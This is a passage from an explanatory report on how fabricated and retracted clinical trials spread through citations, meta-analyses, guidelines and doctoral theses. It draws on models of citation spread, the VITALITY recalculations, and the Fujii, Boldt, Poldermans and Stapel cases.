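In the Matsuyama case, 35 citing papers led to 23 others, so R, the average number of further papers each one leads to, is 23/35, or about 0.66. If R stays the same at each later step, the expected total is 1/(1 − R), or about 2.9 papers for each one at the start, including itself. The 35 papers would eventually become about 102, and a search for citations of Matsuyama would miss 67 of them.

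But this value of R is very uncertain. Many of the 35 papers were only a few years old when the team stopped counting at the end of 2019, and they will have been cited more since. The team also left out the older papers, which had had more time to spread the result. Altogether, 60 papers had described the trial's methods or results without mentioning the retraction, including some published before the retraction, and later articles had cited these papers 1,481 times. Nobody has read most of those articles to see whether they rely on the trial. If 15% of them did, as in the sample, R would be about 3.7.

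The estimate also depends heavily on a single review, by Giudetti and Cagnazzo. The other 34 papers led to only 5 cases, so excluding that review lowers R to 0.15.

| Papers included | Further relying papers | R | Expected total per starting paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 recent papers | 23 | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| The same, without the 2012 review | 5 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| All 60 papers, if 15% of later citations relied on the trial | about 224 | 3.7 | no limit |

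The last row is an extrapolation and is probably too high, because the 15% depends on one unusually influential review. The model also uses the same R at every step, but R could fall as authors describe the trial in less and less detail, or rise if the claim reaches a larger field. One case isn't enough to settle this, and the team chose this one because its citations were already known to be a problem.

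The average also doesn't show how uneven the spread was. Of the 35 papers, 31 led to no further reliance that the team could find. Correcting the few reviews that other people read would limit the damage much more than writing to everyone who cited the trial.

### How repetition makes a claim look established

A claim can also gain authority as it spreads. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed the belief and mapped the 675 citations among them.

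Greenberg identified three distortions. In citation bias, authors cited papers that supported the belief and passed over those that weakened it. In amplification, papers with no data on the question added to the citations supporting the belief. Invention included citing a hypothesis as if it were a fact. According to The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), the most authoritative papers in the network included four from the same laboratory, and two of these used the same data without citing each other. Greenberg found similar distortions in grant applications.

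Greenberg studied only one belief, and his account does not involve fraud. He showed that the belief had more authority than its evidence justified, not that it was false. But other researchers found much the same when they applied his method to surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* maps the citations in 51 follow-up studies. These studies cited one another heavily, while an article questioning whether the surgery worked received only two citations.

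All three distortions could help spread an invented result. Amplification is the closest to indirect reliance, because a reader who sees the claim in six reviews may not realise that all six go back to the same trial.

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a scientific community comes to treat a claim as settled, which they call canonisation. In their model, researchers test a claim repeatedly and publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones. Readers revise their belief after each published result using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, but they don't know that negative results are missing. Testing stops when readers are close enough to certain that the claim is true or false.

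In one of the paper's examples, the claim is false, and readers start by giving it a 10% chance of being true. A test of a false claim wrongly comes out positive 20% of the time, and a test of a true claim wrongly comes out negative 40% of the time. Researchers publish one negative result in ten. Out of 100 tests of this false claim, 20 are positive and 80 negative, but only 8 of the negative ones reach a journal. Readers therefore see 20 positive results out of 28, or 71%. In general, if α is the false-positive rate and ρ is the share of negative results that researchers publish, the share of published tests that support a false claim is

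α / (α + (1 − α)ρ).

Each positive result triples the readers' odds that the claim is true, because a positive result is three times as likely if the claim is true (60%) as if it is false (20%). Each negative result halves those odds. After seven typical publications, five positive and two negative, the readers' belief in the claim has risen from 10% to 87%.

With these error rates, belief in the false claim will tend to fall only if researchers publish more than about 40% of their negative results. With a better test, one that gives false positives 5% of the time and false negatives 20%, publishing about 9% is enough. Even then, a run of chance positives could lead to a false claim being accepted. Nissen and colleagues cite a study of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. It found that researchers had published only 3 of 24 negative trials (12.5%) as negative and had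 presented another 5 as positive. Publishing 12.5% would be far too little in the first example and barely enough in the second. Practices such as trying many analyses until one works make the problem worse by raising the false-positive rate.

Nissen and colleagues also found that true and false claims become easier to tell apart if results get easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance. An editor might well be more interested in a negative result once most people believe the claim.

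The model leaves out fraud and indirect reliance, but it can still give a rough idea of their effects. An invented trial would count as one positive result and raise the readers' belief from 10% to 25%. If they then mistook a review's account of the trial for a second, independent result, their belief would rise to 50%, although nobody had collected any data. How often readers make this mistake is unknown. Real scientists also vary more than the model's readers. They weigh some studies more heavily than others, and many suspect that negative results go unpublished.

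### Why a retraction may not catch up

In *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor simulated how a false claim and its retraction spread by word of mouth. Each person either has heard nothing, believes the false claim, or knows about the retraction. In each round, a randomly chosen person is paired with one of their contacts. Someone who believes the claim passes it on to a contact who has heard nothing. Someone who knows about the retraction passes it on only to a contact who believes the claim, because people who have never heard of a finding have little interest in its withdrawal.

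In the model, if people never stop talking about what they know, the false belief always dies out as long as a chain of contacts links everyone, because each believer eventually meets someone who has heard about the retraction. But if people pass on news only for a limited time, some believers may never hear the correction. Everyone who hears about the retraction accepts it, so false beliefs survive only because people have stopped talking about the subject. These beliefs are most common when people share news for a moderate time, long enough for the claim to spread but not for the retraction to follow it.

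More surprisingly, delaying the retraction can leave fewer people with the false belief at the end. An early retraction reaches few people who care about it, and those who know of it may stop mentioning the retraction before the claim has spread. A later one reaches many people who already believe the claim. This is hardly a reason for journals to wait, since delay also tends to increase how many people believe the claim at some point and how long they believe it, and in science some of those people would be treating patients.

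LaCroix and colleagues found that a retraction works better when it starts from the same person as the false claim, because it can spread along the same connections. When they split the population into two groups with few links between them, a retraction that started in one group was slow to reach believers in the other.

They left out journals and search engines, which can keep alerting thousands of people to a retraction for years. They also assumed that people accept what they hear without weighing evidence, which suits a simple claim about a drug better than a contested theory. The model may be too optimistic about indirect reliance, because in the simulation anyone who believes the claim will recognise the retraction as relevant. A lung researcher who learned about omega-3 from Giudetti and Cagnazzo might see a retraction notice for a paper by Matsuyama and not realise that it bears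 on what they learned.

If the model is right, widely known findings should be easier to retract, because more people will want to hear about the retraction. Memon, West and O'Connor (2026), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested this on 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015. They matched each one with unretracted papers from the same year, journal and discipline that had the same number of citations by the year of the retraction, then compared their citations over the next five years.

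Papers with more citations before their retraction lost more citations afterwards. This result is almost guaranteed, because a paper that would have had 100 citations can lose far more than one that would have had 2. Proportional loss is a fairer test, but it gave weaker evidence. Papers with more than 30 earlier citations lost a larger share than those with 1 to 8, but neither group differed significantly from the papers in between. Highly cited papers also received more mentions in the news and on social media around the time of their retraction, as the model would predict.

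There are exceptions, such as the nutrition trials that Retraction Watch described, which had more than 10,000 citations between them. The researchers who studied them were not surprised that the notices made little difference, because they came years late, when the trials were probably already embedded in the literature. Memon and colleagues, too, counted only citations of the retracted papers themselves. If an author stops citing a famous retracted trial and instead cites a review that repeats its result, the trial's citations will fall and the retraction will appear to have worked.

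## How fabricated trials change meta-analyses and guidelines

When a review describes a false result in words, a sceptical reader can at least look up the trial behind it. A meta-analysis combines the result with others into a single number, and someone who reads only that number can't tell which trials produced it. An invented trial may move the number a lot or hardly at all, depending on its weight and how far its result differs from those of the other trials.

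### The arithmetic of pooling

Many trials report a risk ratio, the risk of an event in the treated group divided by the risk in the comparison group. A ratio of 0.80 means treated patients had 20% less risk, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. Reviewers usually pool the logarithms of these ratios, because on that scale a halving and a doubling of risk are equally far from zero, the value for no difference.

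Each trial also has a standard error, which measures how much its result could vary by chance. In the simplest method, inverse-variance pooling, trial i gets the weight

wᵢ = 1 / SEᵢ²

If θᵢ is the result of trial i and W is the sum of all the weights, the pooled estimate is

(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + …) / W, with a standard error of 1/√W.

Including one more trial, j, shifts this estimate by

(wⱼ / W) × (θⱼ − pooled estimate without j),

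where W includes trial j. The shift is therefore the trial's share of the total weight multiplied by its disagreement with the other trials. A false trial that agrees with the honest ones leaves the estimate where it was, but makes it look more precise than it is.

Suppose the honest trials of a drug pool to a log risk ratio of 0, with a standard error of 0.10. This is a risk ratio of 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.82 to 1.22. Somebody then invents a trial with a log risk ratio of −0.60, which is a 45% cut in risk, and a standard error of 0.15. The honest trials together have a weight of 1/0.10² = 100, and the invented one has 1/0.15² = 44.4, or 31% of the new total. The pooled log risk ratio shifts by 0.31 × −0.60, or about −0.18. The pooled risk ratio is now about 0.83, so a useless drug appears to cut the risk by a sixth.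 The new confidence interval, from 0.71 to 0.98, no longer includes 1, so the result is statistically significant by the usual standard.

The weight depends entirely on the standard error, which a fabricator can make as small as they like. In a trial that compares a measurement on a scale, such as blood pressure, between two groups of n patients each, the weight is n/(2s²), where s is the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much patients differ. Halving the standard deviation quadruples the weight, as would recruiting four times as many patients. Someone making up numbers may well make them too alike. An invented trial with 50 patients per group and a standard deviation of 5 would get twice the weight of an honest trial with 100 per group and a standard deviation of 10. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, the standard error depends on the numbers of patients and events, so a fabricator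 would increase the weight by inventing more of both.

Inverse-variance pooling in this form, often called the fixed-effect method, assumes that every trial measures the same true effect. Many reviewers prefer random-effects pooling, which lets the true effect differ between trials, perhaps because the patients differ. It adds an estimate of that variation, τ², to the square of each trial's standard error, so the weight becomes 1/(SEᵢ² + τ²) and the weights are more equal. An invented trial whose result differs from the others also increases τ², which widens the confidence interval.

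The table shows the results of both methods for the example, using the common DerSimonian–Laird estimate of τ². The genuine evidence is either four equal trials that each find no effect or one large trial that finds none. Both cases give the same result under the fixed-effect method.

| Honest evidence | Pooling method | Invented trial's share of weight | Pooled risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
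| Either version | Fixed-effect | 31% | 0.83 (0.71–0.98) |
| Four equal trials | Random-effects | 23% | 0.87 (0.66–1.15) |
| One large trial | Random-effects | 48% | 0.75 (0.42–1.35) |

Random-effects pooling removes the false significance in both cases. But when the genuine evidence is one large trial, the invented trial gets almost half the weight and the estimate is further from the truth. The wide interval also depends on the invented trial being an outlier. If a fabricator publishes a dozen trials that agree with one another, they will look like consistent evidence, and a genuine trial may look like the outlier.

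### Recalculating without the retracted trials

In the VITALITY project, published as *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) removed retracted trials from thousands of published meta-analyses and pooled the remaining trials again. They started with 1,330 randomised trials from the Retraction Watch database, almost certainly the same set that Lyu and colleagues analysed.

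The team went through 82,398 citations of the retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled at least one of them. These reviews contained 4,095 meta-analyses that compared two treatments and included a retracted trial. Sixty student volunteers who had passed an accuracy test copied out the data. The team first tried to reproduce each published result to within 0.01, and succeeded for 3,902. It then removed the retracted trials and repeated the calculation with the same method.

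| What changed without the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Estimated share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 392 | 8.4% (6.8–10.1%) |
| Statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2–17.9%) |
| Both direction and significance | 218 | 3.9% (2.5–5.2%) |
| Either direction or significance | 866 | 20.6% (18.5–22.8%) |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 659 | 15.7% (13.5–17.9%) |

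The percentages are slightly lower than the raw counts give (392 out of 3,902 is 10%). One review may contain many overlapping meta-analyses that share a retracted trial, so the team used a statistical model that accounts for this clustering.

Some of these changes are smaller than they sound. A risk ratio that moves from 0.99 to 1.01 has changed direction, but both values indicate almost no effect. Results can also gain or lose statistical significance, so the 692 include meta-analyses in which an effect became significant after the retracted trials were removed.

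The 218 meta-analyses in which both direction and significance changed seem the most serious, but they include some that had no trials left to pool. Journals had retracted every trial in 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, and Xu and colleagues counted this as a change in both. They do not report how many of the 218 were of this kind, but it could be most of them. Losing all the evidence on a question may leave a doctor badly placed, but it does not mean that the evidence points the other way.

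Small meta-analyses were more vulnerable to retracted trials. Leaving aside those where every trial was retracted, the odds that the result would change direction were 2.6 times as high in a meta-analysis of 10 studies as in one of 20 or more. Results on harms changed direction more often than results on benefits (11.6% compared with 8.0%). Side effects are usually rarer than the outcomes a treatment is meant to improve, so estimates of them are less certain. A fabricated trial may therefore be more likely to distort a review's conclusions about a drug's safety than about whether it works.

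VITALITY had no comparison group of honest trials, which matters because removing any trial makes an estimate less precise. Suppose a pooled effect is 2.0 standard errors from zero, past the 1.96 needed for significance. Removing an honest trial that has a sixth of the weight and agrees exactly with the others would leave the effect 1.83 standard errors from zero, so it would no longer be significant. Some of the 16.0% would have lost significance in this way even if the removed trials had been honest.

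A rough check is to compare trials that journals retracted because of their data with trials retracted for other reasons. The paper gives nearly the same figures for both. The direction of the result changed in 8.5% of the meta-analyses affected by data problems and 8.0% of the others, and statistical significance changed in 15.7% and 16.0%. However, the figures for the "other reasons" group, including their confidence intervals, are identical to those the paper gives for outcomes that measure benefit. These are different sets of meta-analyses, so this may be a copying error. Estimating the "other reasons" figures from the overall percentages gives about 8% and 17%, which are still close to the figures for data problems, though percentages from this kind of model don't average exactly.

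If that is right, removing a trial changed the result about as often whether or not the journal had objected to its data. Some trials retracted for other reasons may also contain invented data, as Boldt's case suggests, so the comparison can't separate the effect of fraud from the effect of removing a trial. The 16.0% is best read as the share of affected meta-analyses whose significance depended on a retracted trial.

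### Why other recalculations look more reassuring

In a smaller study published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, Graña Possamai and colleagues examined 50 systematic reviews from 25 leading general medical journals. They recalculated 166 meta-analyses without the retracted studies, according to CRESS, the French research centre where part of the team works. The new estimate stayed inside the original confidence interval in 96% of the meta-analyses. Statistical significance changed in 11%, or 18 meta-analyses according to GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors.

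In *What difference might retractions make?*, Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021) looked at 229 meta-analyses published from 2013 to 2016 that cited a retracted study. Fifty of these had included a retracted study in the pooled result and gave enough data to recalculate it. On average, the pooled effect with the retracted study was 98.6% of its size without it, and 96% of the recalculated estimates stayed inside the original interval. Fanelli and colleagues concluded that retractions had a modest effect on meta-analyses.

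| | Meta-analyses recalculated | New estimate inside original interval | Significance changed | Effect changed by half or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 3,902 | not reported | 16.0% | 15.7% |
| Graña Possamai and colleagues | 166 | 96% | 11% | 19% |
| Fanelli and colleagues | 50 | 96% | not reported | not reported |

The three studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Where Graña Possamai's team and Xu's measured the same thing, their results are fairly close. The average reported by Fanelli and colleagues looks reassuring partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. They averaged the ratios on a logarithmic scale, so a meta-analysis whose effect doubled because of a retracted study would exactly offset one whose effect halved. Individual ratios ranged from about 48% to 270%, and an opposite error in another field doesn't help a patient whose treatment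 depends on one of the distorted estimates.

Staying inside the original interval is also an easy test to pass. Let p be the retracted trial's share of the weight, and let z be its disagreement with the other trials, measured in standard errors of that difference. Under fixed-effect pooling, removing the trial moves the estimate by

z × √(p / (1 − p))

standard errors of the original estimate. The new estimate falls outside the original interval only if this is more than 1.96. In VITALITY, retracted trials typically made up a sixth of the trials in a meta-analysis. A trial with a sixth of the weight would need a z above 4.4, an extreme disagreement, to fail the test. The invented trial in the earlier example had 31% of the weight and a z of 3.3, which comes to about 2.2, so even that one only just fails. Significance, by contrast, can change after a tiny shift if the original result was near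 the threshold.

Fanelli and colleagues argue that the retractions would not have drastically changed the conclusions of readers who took the confidence intervals into account. This is reasonable for careful readers, but many people read only the abstract. Graña Possamai's team checked the abstracts and judged that the findings would have had a clinically different meaning in 7 of the 50 reviews (14%).

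The teams also chose their meta-analyses differently. Fanelli's team took one result from each paper, normally the first that included the retracted study. Xu's team took every result, including separate analyses of subgroups, which tend to contain fewer trials, so removing one tends to change the result more. The leading journals in Graña Possamai's sample may also publish larger reviews than most journals do.

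Fanelli's team expected retracted studies to exaggerate effects. In 25 meta-analyses, the retracted study had problems with its data, methods or results, and the effects with that study included were about 107% of the size recalculated without it. In the other 25, the figure was 91%. When the team left out two extreme cases, this difference shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.

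Individual trials can matter much more than these averages suggest. Fanelli and colleagues describe a trial of apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, in which one clinical site in China had falsified data. The results of 10 of the 22 meta-analyses that included the trial changed significantly when researchers allowed for the problem. The trial still had a significant positive result without any of its Chinese data, so the falsification had not created the drug's apparent benefit. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* describes a meta-analysis that found that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin reduced deaths from Covid-19. The finding disappeared when researchers excluded two publications.

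All these figures concern reviews already known to contain a retracted study, and such reviews are a small minority. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (Tang and Cai, 2025) checked 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences against 10,409 retracted articles from paper mills. It found 299 reviews (0.15%) that used at least one of these articles as evidence, but did not test whether removing them would change the reviews' results. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* covers 9,323 Cochrane reviews, of which only 32 had pooled a study by an author with 24 or more retractions.

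Reviewers therefore pooled a much smaller share of the retracted paper-mill articles than of the retracted trials. Much of the paper mills' output is probably laboratory work or other research that a review of treatments would leave out. Both percentages are minimum estimates, because they depend on somebody having exposed the authors or retracted the papers. *Beyond retractions*, a comment on Xu's study from the BMJ Group, describes retractions as the tip of a much larger iceberg.

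### From reviews to guidelines

Xu and colleagues summarised their findings by saying that, on average, a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews, and each of those reviews contaminates about three guidelines. Their data support far fewer than the nine guidelines per trial that multiplying these figures would give.

Most of the 1,330 retracted trials never entered a meta-analysis. The figure of three reviews per trial applies only to the 312 (23.5%) that did. Dividing the 847 reviews by those 312 trials gives 2.7 per trial, while dividing by all 1,330 gives 0.64.

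The guideline figure covers only the 68 reviews that contained the 218 most heavily affected meta-analyses. The team found 157 guideline documents that used these reviews, or 2.3 per review. It did not search for guidelines that used the other 779 reviews, most of which were less distorted. The 157 documents amount to about one for every two of the 312 pooled trials.

This average may be too low, because the search covered only documents in English and missed any guideline that relied on a trial directly. It could also be too high as a count of guidelines, since only 89 of the 157 documents were guidelines in the narrow sense. The rest were consensus statements, position statements and similar documents.

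A guideline can cite a review without using the result that changed. *Nuancing the Interpretation of the Impact of Retracted Trials* (He, Zhai and Zhang, 2025), a reply to Xu's team, points out that panels also consider how certain the evidence is, which outcomes matter and what patients want. A single weak study may have no influence on the recommendation. The reply suggests giving more weight to distortions that affect outcomes such as death than to those that affect indirect measures.

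One example comes from a guideline on infertility. In 2014 Liu and colleagues compared two drugs that stimulate ovulation, letrozole and clomiphene, by counting dominant follicles, the ovarian structures ready to release an egg. Across four trials, letrozole produced an average of 0.40 fewer follicles than clomiphene, but the confidence interval ran from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more, so the difference was not significant. When Xu's team removed the one retracted trial, the other three showed an average of 0.20 more follicles with letrozole, with a much narrower confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.23 more.

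Under fixed-effect pooling, removing a trial can't make the interval narrower, so the original analysis must have allowed for differences between the trials. The retracted trial's result apparently differed so much from the others that it hid their consistency. In 2019 the Canadian Fertility and Andrology Society cited this review in a guideline. It advised doctors not to offer letrozole's class of drugs alone to couples with unexplained infertility, because they had no advantage over clomiphene. This could still be good advice, because an extra fifth of a follicle doesn't show that more couples would have a baby.

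Guideline panels also cite retracted papers directly. In a 2025 conference abstract, *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared the references in 20,553 guidelines with a list of retracted publications. They found 107 guidelines that cited a paper more than five years after its retraction. They also checked by hand a random sample of 42 cases in which a guideline appeared to cite a paper after its retraction. None of these guidelines acknowledged the retraction, only two expressed any doubt about the paper, and most used it as background or to support a claim or recommendation. The researchers couldn't find a retraction notice for four of the papers, so their list has some errors.

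Government rules can also draw on contaminated reviews. In January 2023 the US government added uterine cancers to its list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. The rule cited a review, and Tang and Cai found that this review had used at least five paper-mill articles. They did not examine whether those articles affected the rule.

### Fujii and drugs for nausea

In 2006 Carlisle and colleagues reviewed drugs that prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery, the subject of Yoshitaka Fujii's trials. In one of their meta-analyses, which covered 19 trials, patients who took droperidol were 36% more likely to feel nauseous than those who took granisetron (risk ratio 1.36, interval 1.05 to 1.77). A doctor could reasonably have concluded that granisetron was the better drug.

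Journals have since retracted 16 of those 19 trials. The other three give a risk ratio of 0.94, with an interval from 0.67 to 1.33, so granisetron's apparent advantage disappears. The corrected estimate is also well outside the original interval, unlike nearly all those in the two smaller recalculation studies. Xu and colleagues, who report the figures, do not name the 16 trials' authors, but Fujii's record makes him the obvious source of most.

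Pooling studies protects against one bad study because the others outweigh it. In this meta-analysis, the retracted trials far outnumbered the three that have not been retracted, so a reviewer who looked for outliers might well have questioned those three.

In 2014, two years after Fujii's dismissal, the Society for Ambulatory Anaesthesia cited Carlisle's review in its guideline on nausea after surgery. The guideline did not use the review's comparison of droperidol with granisetron, so the distortion in that comparison does not seem to have spread through the guideline.

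The guideline did use the review's evidence on side effects. The review had pooled eight trials that compared droperidol with a placebo, and found no difference in dizziness (risk ratio 1.01). Journals have retracted all eight, so no evidence remains in that meta-analysis. The guideline described the safety of these drugs as "well established" and referred to "valid meta-analyses". That statement covers several drugs and many side effects, so losing the evidence on dizziness does not make it false, but the panel had less support for it than the review suggested.

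### Boldt and hydroxyethyl starch

Doctors give hydroxyethyl starch solution through a drip to replace lost fluid. Joachim Boldt was a leading authority on its use. Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues (2013), in *Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury*, pooled trials that compared the starch with other fluids in critically ill patients. They calculated the risk of death with and without seven trials by Boldt.

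With Boldt's trials included, the risk ratio for death was 1.07 (interval 1.00 to 1.14), so the evidence of harm was borderline. Excluding them raised the ratio to 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) and the estimated number of extra deaths from 1.2 to 1.5 for every 100 patients who received starch. 2 Minute Medicine's *Fluid replacement with hydroxyethyl starch increases risk of mortality* reports a ratio of 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12) for Boldt's seven trials alone.

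These figures make it possible to check the shift formula on a real case. The published intervals imply a weight of about 90 for Boldt's trials and 816 for the others, which gives Boldt a share of roughly 10%. The logarithms of 0.91 and 1.09 are −0.094 and 0.086, so the predicted shift is

0.10 × (−0.094 − 0.086) = −0.018.

Including Boldt's trials lowers the risk ratio from 1.09 to 1.07, as published. His trials had 590 of the 10,880 patients, or 5%, but about twice that share of the weight. This is probably because a larger share of his patients died, since a trial's weight depends on the number of deaths as well as the number of patients.

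Removing Boldt's trials made the evidence of harm clearer, and Zarychanski's team concluded that doctors should not use starch for these patients. Without those trials, they also found that starch increased the risk of kidney failure by 27% and the need for treatments such as dialysis by 32%. Yet by the test that Fanelli's and Graña Possamai's teams used, this meta-analysis was hardly affected, because the corrected estimate of 1.09 is well inside the original interval.

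Zarychanski and colleagues left the seven trials out of their analysis because journals had retracted other papers by Boldt. Several of his papers had turned out to be fabricated, according to *Reporting bias in trials of volume resuscitation with hydroxyethyl starch*, but nobody had established that the results of these seven were false. Journals had not retracted the seven at the time of the analysis, so a researcher who removed only retracted trials would have kept them all.

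Boldt's influence was also weaker by 2013 than it would have been a few years earlier. *Starch Wars*, a history of the European restrictions on starch that began in 2013, describes several large trials from 2008 to 2012, one of them with 7,000 patients. According to *Hydroxyethyl starch for intravenous volume replacement* (2013), an editorial published with Zarychanski's study, a few trials carried 56% of the total weight. Without them, Boldt's share would have been about 22% rather than 10%. A fabricated trial can do more damage to a meta-analysis early on, when there are few large honest trials to dilute its effect.

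### Poldermans and beta blockers before surgery

In 1999 Don Poldermans and his colleagues published DECREASE I, a trial of beta blockers in patients having operations other than heart surgery. They stopped it early because far more patients seemed to survive with the drug. Trials that stop early for this reason tend to exaggerate the benefit even when the data are genuine, since researchers are most likely to stop when chance has made the drug look good.

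The trial had a large influence on American hospitals, according to *Quantity Over Quality*. A federal agency identified beta blockers before surgery as a clear opportunity to improve safety, and another national body put them on its list of 30 safe practices. Two other organisations made their use a measure of the quality of hospital care. Poldermans later reported a further survival benefit among intermediate-risk patients in DECREASE IV.

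*Addressing the Global Burden of Trauma in Major Surgery* describes a review of studies published up to October 2005, which found that beta blockers did not reduce heart attacks, deaths or time in hospital. In 2007 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association nevertheless recommended them, based on retrospective analyses and two small trials. A correct meta-analysis of the whole field may therefore have little effect on a guideline if the panel writing it gives more weight to a few striking results.

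In 2008, POISE, a trial of more than 8,000 patients, found fewer heart attacks but more deaths and strokes among those taking a beta blocker. After Poldermans was dismissed in 2011, the doubts about his data extended to the DECREASE trials. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications*, a review of existing meta-analyses, finds that the meta-analyses with a low risk of bias agree with POISE. It cites an estimate equivalent to about 139 fewer heart attacks, 47 more deaths and 28 more strokes for every 10,000 patients treated.

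We can't calculate from these figures how many people died because of the DECREASE trials. Some doctors would have prescribed beta blockers anyway, since other early studies had also suggested a benefit, and others may have ignored the guidelines. The drugs also may not be harmful for everyone. In its 2017 guideline, the Brazilian Society of Cardiology described a retrospective study of more than 780,000 patients, in which beta blockers were associated with fewer deaths among high-risk patients but no benefit, and possibly harm, among low-risk patients. Because the study was not randomized, the difference may reflect which patients doctors chose to treat.

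## Doctoral theses built on fabricated data

A doctoral student whose supervisor fabricated the data has much more to lose than a reviewer who learns that one trial in a meta-analysis is invented. The reviewer can remove the trial and repeat the calculation, but the data may account for most of the student's work over several years, and her plans for the next few years probably depend on them too.

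A student given fabricated data usually analyses it in good faith. The results become chapters of her thesis, and journals publish some of them as articles. She may then cite the findings in a grant application or design new experiments to extend them. According to Scientific American's *Failing the scientists-in-training*, students' projects generally build on what the head of the research group has already found. A supervisor who makes up results is therefore probably wasting his students' time even if they collect all their own data.

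### How Stapel's data reached his students

The social psychologist Diederik Stapel worked at the universities of Amsterdam, Groningen and Tilburg, which each appointed a committee to examine his research. The Tilburg committee (Levelt, Groenhuijsen and Hagenaars, 2011) published the first findings, with contributions from Groningen, in *Interim-rapportage inzake door Prof. Dr. D.A. Stapel gemaakte inbreuk op wetenschappelijke integriteit*.

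Most often, Stapel and a student or colleague discussed a study at length and prepared the questionnaires together, but nobody filled them in. Stapel then made up a dataset that confirmed most of their predictions. At other times he offered a student or colleague a dataset that he claimed to have had for years but never had time to analyse.

He also used his two jobs as a cover story. *Falende wetenschap* (2012), the final report of the Levelt, Noort and Drenth Committees, describes how he told students in Tilburg that he could have a study run in Groningen, and students in Groningen that the Tilburg laboratory could run it.

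The Groningen committee strongly suspected that Diederik Stapel also added invented data to real data, or changed the real data, when a first look suggested that the results would not support the hypothesis. A thesis could therefore contain real and false data from the same experiment, which makes it harder to tell which results are still usable.

### From 19 theses to 10

The interim report listed 19 theses, although The Scientist wrote at the time that the fraud could affect 21. DutchNews' *Stapel’s reign of error* (2011) quoted a statement on Tilburg University's website that only one thesis was completely clean, but this seems to refer to the six theses from Tilburg.

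| | Tilburg | Groningen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theses named in the interim report | 6 | 13 | 19 |
| Cleared | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Invented data established | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| In doubt | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Theses examined for the final report | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Fraudulent data established | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The Groningen committee examined how far each student had collected, entered, analysed and interpreted the data without Stapel. It cleared six theses because Stapel had been the supervisor in name only or because the student had controlled all the data throughout. It had doubts about the other seven, including where some of the data had come from and whether the student had always controlled them.

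Over the following year, the committees and their statisticians compared the surviving datasets with the questionnaires and the published results. They also asked Stapel to sort the theses into good, doubtful and tainted, but did not rely on his memory alone. They established fraud in ten theses, seven from Groningen and three from Tilburg (University of Groningen, 2012), and in 55 publications.

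The ten theses may be only partly fraudulent. The Tilburg and Groningen committees called a publication fraudulent if at least one of its studies was, and Levelt later described the ten theses as "at least partly" fraudulent. In the three from Tilburg, one or more chapters used invented data. The other eight theses are not necessarily sound, because when the committees did not find fraud, they concluded only that they could not establish any.

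Fraud was about as common in the theses as in the papers. The committees established fraud in 10 of the 18 theses (56%) and in 55 of the 105 publications they examined from Stapel's Groningen and Tilburg years (52%). Some students had run their own experiments, which may explain why the share was not much higher for theses, even though a thesis usually contains more studies than a paper and so has more chances to include a false one.

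The students had to wait for these verdicts while looking for jobs and applying for grants. One in Tilburg was due to defend her thesis on 7 October 2011, but postponed the ceremony as soon as she heard about the fraud. Because co-authors had asked for quick answers, the committees published their conclusions online as they reached them, generally giving theses priority over other publications. Even so, the first Tilburg results did not appear until April 2012. They confirmed invented data in three theses, as reported in Univers' *Committee Levelt*. The first Groningen results came later and covered only two theses, both with manipulated data, according to Univers' *Noort Commission*.

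### Why the students kept their degrees

The Tilburg committee found no case in which a student had known that the data were invented or had been culpably ignorant of it. It advised that the fraud should not affect degrees already awarded. The Groningen committee agreed after interviewing the students there. In its *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011), the University of Groningen announced that it would not revoke any degrees.

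Levelt's second reason, quoted by DutchNews, was that the students had shown they could do research independently and write a paper, which he thought was enough to justify the doctoral title. On this view, a doctorate certifies a person's ability, so it can stand even if the findings are discarded. A student who correctly analyses an invented dataset uses the same statistical skills as one who analyses a real one.

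The argument is weaker for the practical side of research. A student who never recruited a participant or dealt with a failed experiment has missed part of the training, through no fault of her own. The committee's recommendations addressed this problem. Times Higher Education's *Black hole at heart of star's collapse* reports that the committee wanted future students to have two supervisors and collect their own data.

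Whether someone keeps a doctorate does not always depend on whether the thesis data were real. Stapel gave his own back to the University of Amsterdam in November 2011, although investigators there had found no evidence of fraud in his thesis. His students kept their doctorates even when their theses contained data he had made up.

### Why theses are hard to correct

Letting the degrees stand left open what should happen to the theses. The Tilburg committee said the universities should make the problems with the data public so that any wrong conclusions would have no further effect. But journals can't retract theses, because they don't publish them, so the university that awarded the degree must decide whether and how to warn readers.

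A journal can retract a fraudulent article and explain why. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* did this with a 2002 paper on emotion by Stapel and two colleagues, which other papers had cited 68 times before the retraction. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced, there was most likely fraud in the data Stapel had supplied, and his co-authors had not known about it.

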